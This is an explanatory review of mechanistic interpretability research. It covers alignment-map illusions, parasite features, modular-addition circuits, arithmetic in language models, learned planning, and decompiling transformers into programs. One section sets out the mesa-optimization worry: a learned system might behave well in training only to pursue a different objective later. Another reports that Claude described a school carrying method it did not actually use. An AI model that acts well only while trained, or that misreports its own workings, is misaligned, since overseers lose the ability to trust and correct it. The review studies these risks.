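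For x = 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. The direction therefore appears to be where the network stores x, although the third unit, which normally carries x, still holds 1.

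Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They argue that it should be common in language models, because an MLP has many directions that its output matrix ignores. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in a GPT-2 MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of names, but earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, but in this case further experiments confirmed its role.

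In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a direction isn't flawed just because it partly overlaps with what later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues had tested for illusions by removing the ignored part of a direction and checking whether patching still worked. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the copying network, which is the correct answer. Patching the remaining part gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

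That figure depends on the length of the remaining part. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length 1. The patch then gives the full 5, but the illusory direction does too. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this example, with or without rescaling. Holding the second unit at 0, its value for every real input, does distinguish them, because the output after the illusory patch drops to 1 while patching the third unit still gives 5.

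Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The directions in its MLP layers had an interchange-intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the answers right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the scores of the two names move toward each other, and a patch can shift these scores considerably without changing which name the model chooses. The toy example shows that misleading directions are possible, but the GPT-2 directions, at 4.2%, would have failed the usual test.

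### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of the problem, in which the map connects two unrelated features that the model may actually use. Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. One direction in some layer controls this choice. They add a neuron to that layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

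Now consider an absurd algorithm that uses the subject's gender to choose the verb. It continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Suppose the number direction has the value −0.5 for both sentences, since both subjects are singular, and the model writes "are" when it is above 0. Together with the inert neuron, the activations are then

man: (−1, −0.5)
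woman: (1, −0.5)

Patching from "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between these two axes adds 1 to both values and gives (0, 0.5). The model now outputs "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. The gender neuron still affects nothing by itself. The alignment map makes the size of the change along the number direction depend on the gender neuron, but the model contains no such connection.

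Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can then match the corresponding algorithm if the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. They also prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

Real models have no added neurons, but they contain many directions that could play the same role. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control the verb's number in held-out sentences. This rule is easy to reject because the unpatched model writes singular verbs after "the woman". Parasites are harder to reject when the proposed algorithm gives the right outputs.

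Two-digit addition is such a case. To add 27 and 64, the usual method adds 7 and 4, carries the one, and gets 91. Patching in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations failed to find a carry variable, but the more flexible maps found one that did well on this test.

Sutter and colleagues then moved the model's state within the two dimensions where the map had located the carry, and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the direction that changed the answer by ten was perpendicular to it. For a genuine feature in Pythia, whether the subject is singular or plural, the direction that separated the two cases and the direction that changed the output could align.

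Removing both dimensions from the model reduced its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as removing two random dimensions. The model could have compensated for the loss in later layers, so this alone isn't conclusive. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the separating direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry variable would not allow. Together, these results are good evidence for a parasite, but they don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model might store one in a form that these maps can't reach.

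### Restricting the maps, or the claim

One reply to these results is to allow only simple maps. One reason to prefer linear maps is that later layers can easily read information that lies along a line. In the 2025 Pythia experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps tracked the model's own progress at the task much more closely than nonlinear maps did. However, some small recurrent networks store sequences in a nonlinear form that linear maps would miss. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained language model. Parasite features also show that even linear maps can be too flexible.

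Another reply is to require that a match also hold on new inputs. This rules out maps that memorized their training data, like those that failed on new names. It rules out parasitic maps only if the new inputs are of a different type from the training data, since those maps worked on held-out examples of the same type.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction differently, by separating implementation from explanation. Philosophers have faced a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under loose definitions, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also stand in the same causal relations as the computation's parts. The 2025 theorem raises the problem again, even for causal definitions.

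Geiger and colleagues are willing to count a network as implementing an algorithm if a map specifies exactly how to change the network's activations to get any result the algorithm predicts, however contrived the map is. But they deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child compares two pairs of shapes or faces by judging each pair first, the same method should work with arrows. An algorithm that the network encodes in its own usual way is more likely to support such predictions than one that exists only through a complicated map.

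This keeps the definition consistent but makes "implements" a weak claim. A successful match with an unrestricted map shows almost nothing about how the network normally gets its answers, so a claim that a trained model uses an algorithm needs more evidence.

### What a claim of implementation should show

- **Outputs:** The unpatched network gives the algorithm's answers, including on inputs where rival algorithms would answer differently.
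- **Variables and map:** The claim states which part of the network holds each variable and what kind of map connects them.
- **Interventions:** Patching gives the predicted answers for many pairs of inputs, chosen so that rival algorithms predict something else.
- **New inputs:** The same map, without retraining, works on inputs of a different kind, such as new names or longer lists.
- **Normal use:** Disabling the variable's location harms the task more than disabling a random location of the same size, or the researcher can show which backup takes over.
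- **Controls:** The method recovers the right algorithm in compiled networks with known answers, and finds no match for absurd algorithms or in untrained networks.

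## Which algorithms have been found in trained networks?

The most complete account of an algorithm found in a trained network is for modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock (modulo 12, 10 + 3 = 1). The task is small enough that researchers can test every possible input and examine every unit of the network.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP units to add numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but it failed on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

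The method in the trained weights treats each number as an angle. The embedding turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding 113 to a moves the point through k full circles and back to the same place, so the wraparound takes care of itself. The network then has to add two angles, which it can do with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
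sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP supply the products. The output layer gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can be weights of the output matrix. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate.

With a single frequency k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

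Nanda and colleagues checked the method at several points. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network use five of them. Along the directions that the output matrix reads, the cosine and sine of the sum explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Removing the five key frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful.

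Knowing the key frequencies also let researchers track how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the circular method gradually formed, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks never generalized on this task.

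### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock. It needs multiplication, which attention can provide because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values. To see what a network would do without this multiplication, they held the attention weights constant and trained the network to add modulo 59. It still reached perfect accuracy, using a method they call the Pizza.

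Constant attention averages the points for a and b, which gives the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, all the following pairs add up to 8:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 120° | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 0.5 |
| 9 and 11 | 300° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | none | 0 |

The midpoints lie on one line through the center. Doubling 120° gives 240°, which is 8 o'clock, and doubling 300° gives 600°, which is also 240° after subtracting a full circle. A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

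The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the center regardless of their sum. In general, the Pizza's score for a candidate c is the Clock's score times a factor that shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Researchers can use this factor to test which method a network uses. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave only 33% accuracy. The full network has several circles with different frequencies, so numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

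Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza, and those with mostly learned attention learned the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. These results cover only the minority of networks that arranged their numbers in clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study.

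Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They argue that each first-layer MLP unit receives one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b. If the two waves are aligned, a group of such units contains only the sum of the two points, and the Pizza also starts from this sum. They found this pattern in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, too. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of units with the same frequency. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, learned and constant attention produced nearly the same pattern.

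This is a good reason to doubt the original division, because the MLP appears to start from the same quantities in both kinds of network. Still, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in one of Zhong and colleagues' two networks and much less in the other. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description of an algorithm should be.

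A more abstract description might cover both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes its networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every group.

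An unsuitable measurement can hide an algorithm, as happened with modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found that networks trained on it use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the choice of frequencies. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two such numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies, as networks do for addition, and that its method was addition on a circle.

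### Adding 36 and 59 in a language model

The small transformers were trained only on modular addition, whereas language models learn to add from ordinary text. Three groups of researchers have given different accounts of how language models do it. The language models they studied are small by current standards. In the tests below, each number is short enough to be a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

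Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Using activation patching, they found a circuit, or set of components, that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's arithmetic performance. In the middle and late layers, about 200 MLP units per layer (1.5%) were enough. Most of these units follow a simple rule. For "226 − 68 =", one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of one operand, such as whether it is even. Each unit has a small effect, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

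Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match 91% of the important units to at least one such rule. Turning off all the units for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. In Pythia, turning off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. More rule-following units applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules.

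Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. To add 36 and 59, the position on the period-10 circle would start at 6 and move 9 steps, ending at 5. The position on the period-100 circle would end at 95.

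They tested the description by patching, replacing the activation for one number in GPT-J with the nine values of the helix for a second number. This raised the score of the answer for the second number by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the second number's real activation and 6.1 for nine directions chosen by principal component analysis. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The helix did worse than principal component analysis on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

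In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced its MLPs with a more interpretable approximation made of 30 million features, traced which features influenced which, and tested their conclusions by changing features in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a lookup table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, which combines with the estimate to give 95.

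The lookup-table feature also helps with sums that are not written out as arithmetic. In a list of references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the feature helps predict that 1995 ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

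### Do the three accounts conflict?

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different parts of the process. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 has a period of 10, and a unit that responds to sums between 150 and 180 follows a slower pattern. Both can take their input from a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of GPT-J's most important units as mixtures of the helix's line and waves, and these descriptions preserved about 75% of the units' performance. So the model could store numbers as a helix, with individual units applying the heuristics to them. The rough and exact paths in Claude are groups of features that each cover part of the answer.

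The accounts differ on the step that combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it works like the Clock, by multiplying waves. A lookup table for last digits would produce the same final position on the circle of period 10 without using trigonometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the combining step in GPT-J, and they acknowledge that the model may combine the Clock with other methods. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. There is good evidence that the models represent numbers as helices when they add, but less evidence that they use the Clock algorithm to add them.

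None of the three groups describes the school method of carrying a one. (The carry variable that an alignment map seemed to find in Llama was probably a parasite feature.) When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method, including the carried one. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

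### Tracking a shuffled row

Readers of a story or a computer program often have to keep track of the result of a series of changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this ability in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* using lists of permutations, the task used earlier to show the limits of a single pass. They trained some language models on the task from scratch and fine-tuned others already trained on ordinary text.

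The researchers started with several possible algorithms and predicted what activation patching would show if the model used each one. The test uses two lists of eight permutations that differ only in the first permutation. The experimenter runs the model on one list but, at a chosen layer, replaces the activations at the first few positions with those from the other list. The model's answer changes to the correct answer for the other list only if those positions still contain all the information about the first permutation that later layers will use.

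If the model works through the list one permutation per layer, this information moves forward one position per layer, so the experimenter has to restore 1, 2, 3 and then 4 positions. In a parallel scan, that number doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. A constant-depth method would move the information to the end in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

The models consistently learned one of two methods. One resembles the parallel scan. The other first determines whether the final permutation is even or odd, which depends only on the number of odd permutations in the list. This rules out half of the possible results, and a scan then selects among the rest. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of a constant-depth method. The looped networks of Zhang and colleagues did process similar lists serially.

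Which of the two methods a model learned varied from run to run. The choice could greatly affect performance on long lists, because models had trouble learning a reliable version of the parity-based method. An intermediate training task could steer a model toward either method by encouraging or discouraging the use of parity. These results show what language models can learn when trained on permutations, and they suggest a mechanism for tracking events in a story, but the models might use a different mechanism for ordinary text.

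### Mesa-optimization and why search matters

Addition and permutations have fixed procedures, but many problems require choosing among possible actions. A network could use a learned response to the current situation, or it could search, which means predicting where several plans lead and picking the best.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The term refers to training that produces a network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system.

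The danger is that this internal objective may differ from the one the developers used in training. Suppose an agent trains only in mazes whose exit is in the top right corner. Searching for a route to the exit and searching for a route to that corner produce the same behavior, so they earn the same reward. In a maze with the exit elsewhere, an agent that searches for the corner would still find a route competently, but to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues were especially concerned about a system whose search selects good behavior in training only because that helps it achieve a different objective later. If a network does contain a search, researchers can at least look for the part that scores the plans.

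To show that a network searches, researchers need to show that it represents alternatives and that some evaluation of them determines which one it follows. Evidence that it represents a future step is not enough on its own. A chess player who has memorized an opening knows the next three moves without comparing them with anything.

In-context gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues have also called mesa-optimization, optimizes predictions but doesn't compare future actions or their consequences.

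### Sokoban, chess and rhyme

The strongest evidence of learned search comes from studies of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are recurrent convolutional networks trained by reinforcement learning, without any built-in search or model of the game.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. The probes revealed whole routes before the agent had moved. When the researchers changed the representations of these routes, the agent followed the altered route, so the plans affect its behavior. The plans appeared at the same time in training as the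 agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra computation before acting.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later described parts of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels of the network store the planned moves for each direction. Convolution weights extend the plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much as in classical bidirectional search. Activation strength acts as a value that determines which branch survives and when the network backtracks. The network therefore compares alternatives, but unlike a textbook search, it plans for each box separately, and every layer has its own plans and values. An objective spread out in this way would be harder to find and read than a single stored score.

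For chess, the evidence shows only that a network looks ahead. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined the network alone, which is a transformer that treats each square as a token. In selected tactical positions, patching the activations at the square of a later move in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These results show that future moves influence the present one, but not that the network also works out inferior lines and rejects them.

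Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead when it writes rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Changing them elsewhere had no effect.

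In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features. Their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are the successful ones.

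This case is a little closer to search than the chess result is, because there are two candidate rhymes. But both words could become active simply because they rhyme with "grab it". Nobody has shown that Claude drafts a line for each and compares the results.

### TaxiGPT: a good map and bad directions

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues concluded that transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan hadn't learned the city's street layout. The networks received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The best one, which had trained on random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the map that the researchers drew from its routes contained many streets that don't exist.

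Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of this network, which they call TaxiGPT. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from its activations whether the taxi was there. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the encoded position to another intersection one move from the goal. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

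The network also represents the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%. A separate representation encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals. These two representations are enough to explain much of the network's navigation, and neither requires comparing whole routes.

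The errors arise mainly when the network no longer represents the taxi's position correctly. It stores 4,516 intersections in a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions that represent the intersections therefore overlap, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the network can represent a wrong intersection instead. The destination was typically nine moves away in training but 32 in the test. The position signal became especially weak on long rides when the taxi was far from its destination.

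Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so the network can mistake one for another and still choose a legal turn. Its record of recent positions then often lets it recover. Illegal turns usually require a larger error and occurred on 8.5% of the test rides.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In another test that forced the taxi into detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support their explanation because the change adds only the current position, so the street information still has to come from the network. The remaining failures on detours show that the position signal isn't the only weakness.

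The same methods gave a different result for a network trained on shortest paths. It still had a working compass, but the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections, and it never passed the detour test. Both networks output routes that didn't fit the map of Manhattan, but only the one trained on random walks had learned most of the map.

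## Can a program be extracted from trained weights?

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns a RASP program into transformer weights, and a decompiler would do the reverse. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a model on them. But trained weights are far less orderly than compiled ones, so a decompiler that works on compiled weights may fail on an ordinary network.

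In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues decompile small transformers that they trained in the usual way. They rewrite each whole network as a D-RASP program, remove the lines that make little difference to its output, and replace the remaining learned matrices with simple named operations where they can.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

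The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the vector at each position is the embedding of the token plus the embedding of the position. An attention head compares two such vectors, and multiplying out the sums gives four terms:

(Et + Pp)ᵀ M (Et′ + Pp′) = tᵀ(EᵀME)t′ + tᵀ(EᵀMP)p′ + pᵀ(PᵀME)t′ + pᵀ(PᵀMP)p′

Here t and p are the token and position that the head reads from, t′ and p′ are those it compares them with, E and P are the embedding matrices, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. The matrix EᵀME has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, rather than for each dimension of the residual stream, which has no obvious meaning. A person can therefore look up how strongly one letter attends to another.

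D-RASP gives each of these terms its own line. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Four lines compare tokens and positions, two average the tokens and the positions, and one applies the MLP. Five more lines convert the resulting variables into next-token scores, and the last applies the softmax.

Layer normalization prevents the terms from being separated, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. The method therefore replaces the divisor with a constant. If the replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the network. In practice, the researchers accept a small change.

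The program grows very quickly with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer keeps every variable and adds four averaged versions of it, and the MLP adds a transformed version of each of these five. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The four heads in the fourth layer each compare all pairs of 2,000 variables, which takes 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

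### From 16 million lines to three

The method first prunes connections between whole components, each of which corresponds to many lines of the program, and then expands only what is left, so it never writes the program out in full. Every connection has a gate, and closing the gate replaces its signal with a learned constant. Training adjusts the gates to keep as few connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's.

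For a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, three lines remain:

a = aggregate(token)
scores = project(a, input == output)
prediction = softmax(scores)

Suppose the input is "o b r o" with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the first line averages all six tokens equally, so o gets a share of 2/6, while b, r and the two markers get 1/6 each. The second line multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 to get its score and ignores the markers. The score for o is about 1,667 higher than the next best, so the softmax gives it nearly all the probability.

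The program extracted from a one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and shrank to the same final program. That program gave the same answer as the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and the same answer as the four-layer network on nearly all inputs.

### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

The copying task uses lists without repeated numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. The extracted program is an induction head, as the length-generalization conjecture predicted. The position of 6 stores the number before it, 23, so after writing 23, the program finds that position and outputs 6. A rule for the separator starts the copy, and a constant in the final scores ends it when no numbers are left.

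In the trained network's sorting program, each number attends to the larger numbers in the list, and most strongly to the smallest of them. The MLP then picks the number with the most attention weight. After writing 4 when sorting the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the network therefore writes 9. If no larger number exists, the attention spreads out and the MLP ends the list. The sorting program that Tracr compiles instead computes every number's rank.

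For brackets nested up to four deep, the program averages all tokens equally and compares the shares. It allows the string to end only if opening and closing brackets have equal shares. It allows another opening bracket only if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of the start marker

There is exactly one start marker, so this tests whether fewer than four brackets are open without having to recover the counts.

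These programs are short but not always readable. In the published programs, named operations replaced only 34% of the attention comparisons, 30% of the projections onto output scores, and 19% of the MLP operations. The rest are still learned tables or functions, which a person has to interpret from heat maps. Both the comparison and the MLP in the sorting program are of this kind.

### When decompilation succeeds

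The researchers trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs, where every graded position had to match. For the best network on each task, the results were:

| Tasks | Networks that generalized | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
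|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols, the same tasks on which transformers failed in earlier tests of the conjecture. The conjecture was only that a short program should exist when a network generalizes, and these results show that such networks often contain one.

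Generalization and successful decompilation are less strictly linked across repeated training runs. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different layouts. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, the method decompiled two networks, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. When the task was to copy lists in which no pair of neighbors repeats, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

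The 90% criterion also leaves part of the behavior unexplained. The sorting network was almost always right, but its final program sorted only 90% of lists correctly, so for about one list in ten the network must use something the program lacks. Simplifying a program by replacing learned matrices with named operations can widen the gap. It lowered the match from 92% to 80% on one program for the interleaved votes, and from 94% to 86% on one counting program. The average match over all decompiled networks was still 95%.

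An extracted program also has parts that were not in the trained model. The method learns constants to replace what it removes, and it often retrains an MLP as several smaller MLPs that each take one input. This retraining gives the method some of the freedom that makes flexible alignment maps unreliable.

### Training a network that converts to code

Another option is to restrict the network during training so that the conversion is exact. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) gives every variable its own slot in the residual stream. Each attention head reads fixed variables and selects exactly one position, and each MLP is a lookup table. Training starts with a probability for every possible choice, such as which variable a head reads, and gradually makes the choices definite. An automatic procedure then turns the network into a Python program with identical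 behavior.

On five of seven small algorithmic tasks, this method produced programs with more than 99% accuracy. But the sorting program had about 300 lines, not counting its output weights, for lists of at most eight tokens. For early output positions, one of its heads attends to a 1 in the list, and for later positions to a 4. If it finds that number, the program becomes more likely to output it at that position. The program sorts the list by combining many such rules, so although the code describes the network perfectly, it contains no general sorting procedure.

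Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training, because for many of the tasks they could write a perfect program of the permitted form that training did not find.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related design, the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is a list of single numbers. Attention copies numbers between positions, and each small MLP usually combines just two of them. After training, a program checks whether each head reads from a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. A search then looks for a simple formula that reproduces each MLP.

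For example, one network learned to tell whether the last two bits, x and y, differ. The extracted code contains this line for the MLP:

v = 3.57(y − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

The output adds −0.56v to small multiples of x and y. Multiplying out and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. This formula computes exclusive or exactly, although nothing in the raw code looks like it.

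The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their accuracy was 67% on division by three and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. The benchmark left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, so the success rate doesn't apply to algorithms in general.

The design of such a network also affects which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two neighboring numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally used an MLP to compute y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the network learned to select the larger number with attention instead. Code extracted from a restricted network therefore describes that network reliably, but an ordinary transformer trained on the same data may learn a different algorithm.

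### Python programs for attention heads

Neither approach has produced a program for a whole language model. By the line-count formula above, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would start with about 6 × 10³² lines of D-RASP. The method avoids writing these out, but it works only if nearly everything can be removed from the network. In their slides on the work, the researchers say that a whole language model probably has no short RASP program, though it may contain short subprograms for particular tasks.

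In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) set the smaller goal of predicting which tokens each attention head attends to. They recorded the attention patterns of every head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B on simple children's stories. For each head, they gave another language model the strongest patterns and asked for a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

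They scored a program by the overlap between its predicted attention weights and the real ones:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

If a head divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two words and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The researchers then matched each head with the best-fitting program from the whole collection. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, that program had been written for a different head. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. Many of the best-fitting programs simply attend to the first token.

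Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by substituting them for heads in the running models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks did not fall significantly until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what these heads do.

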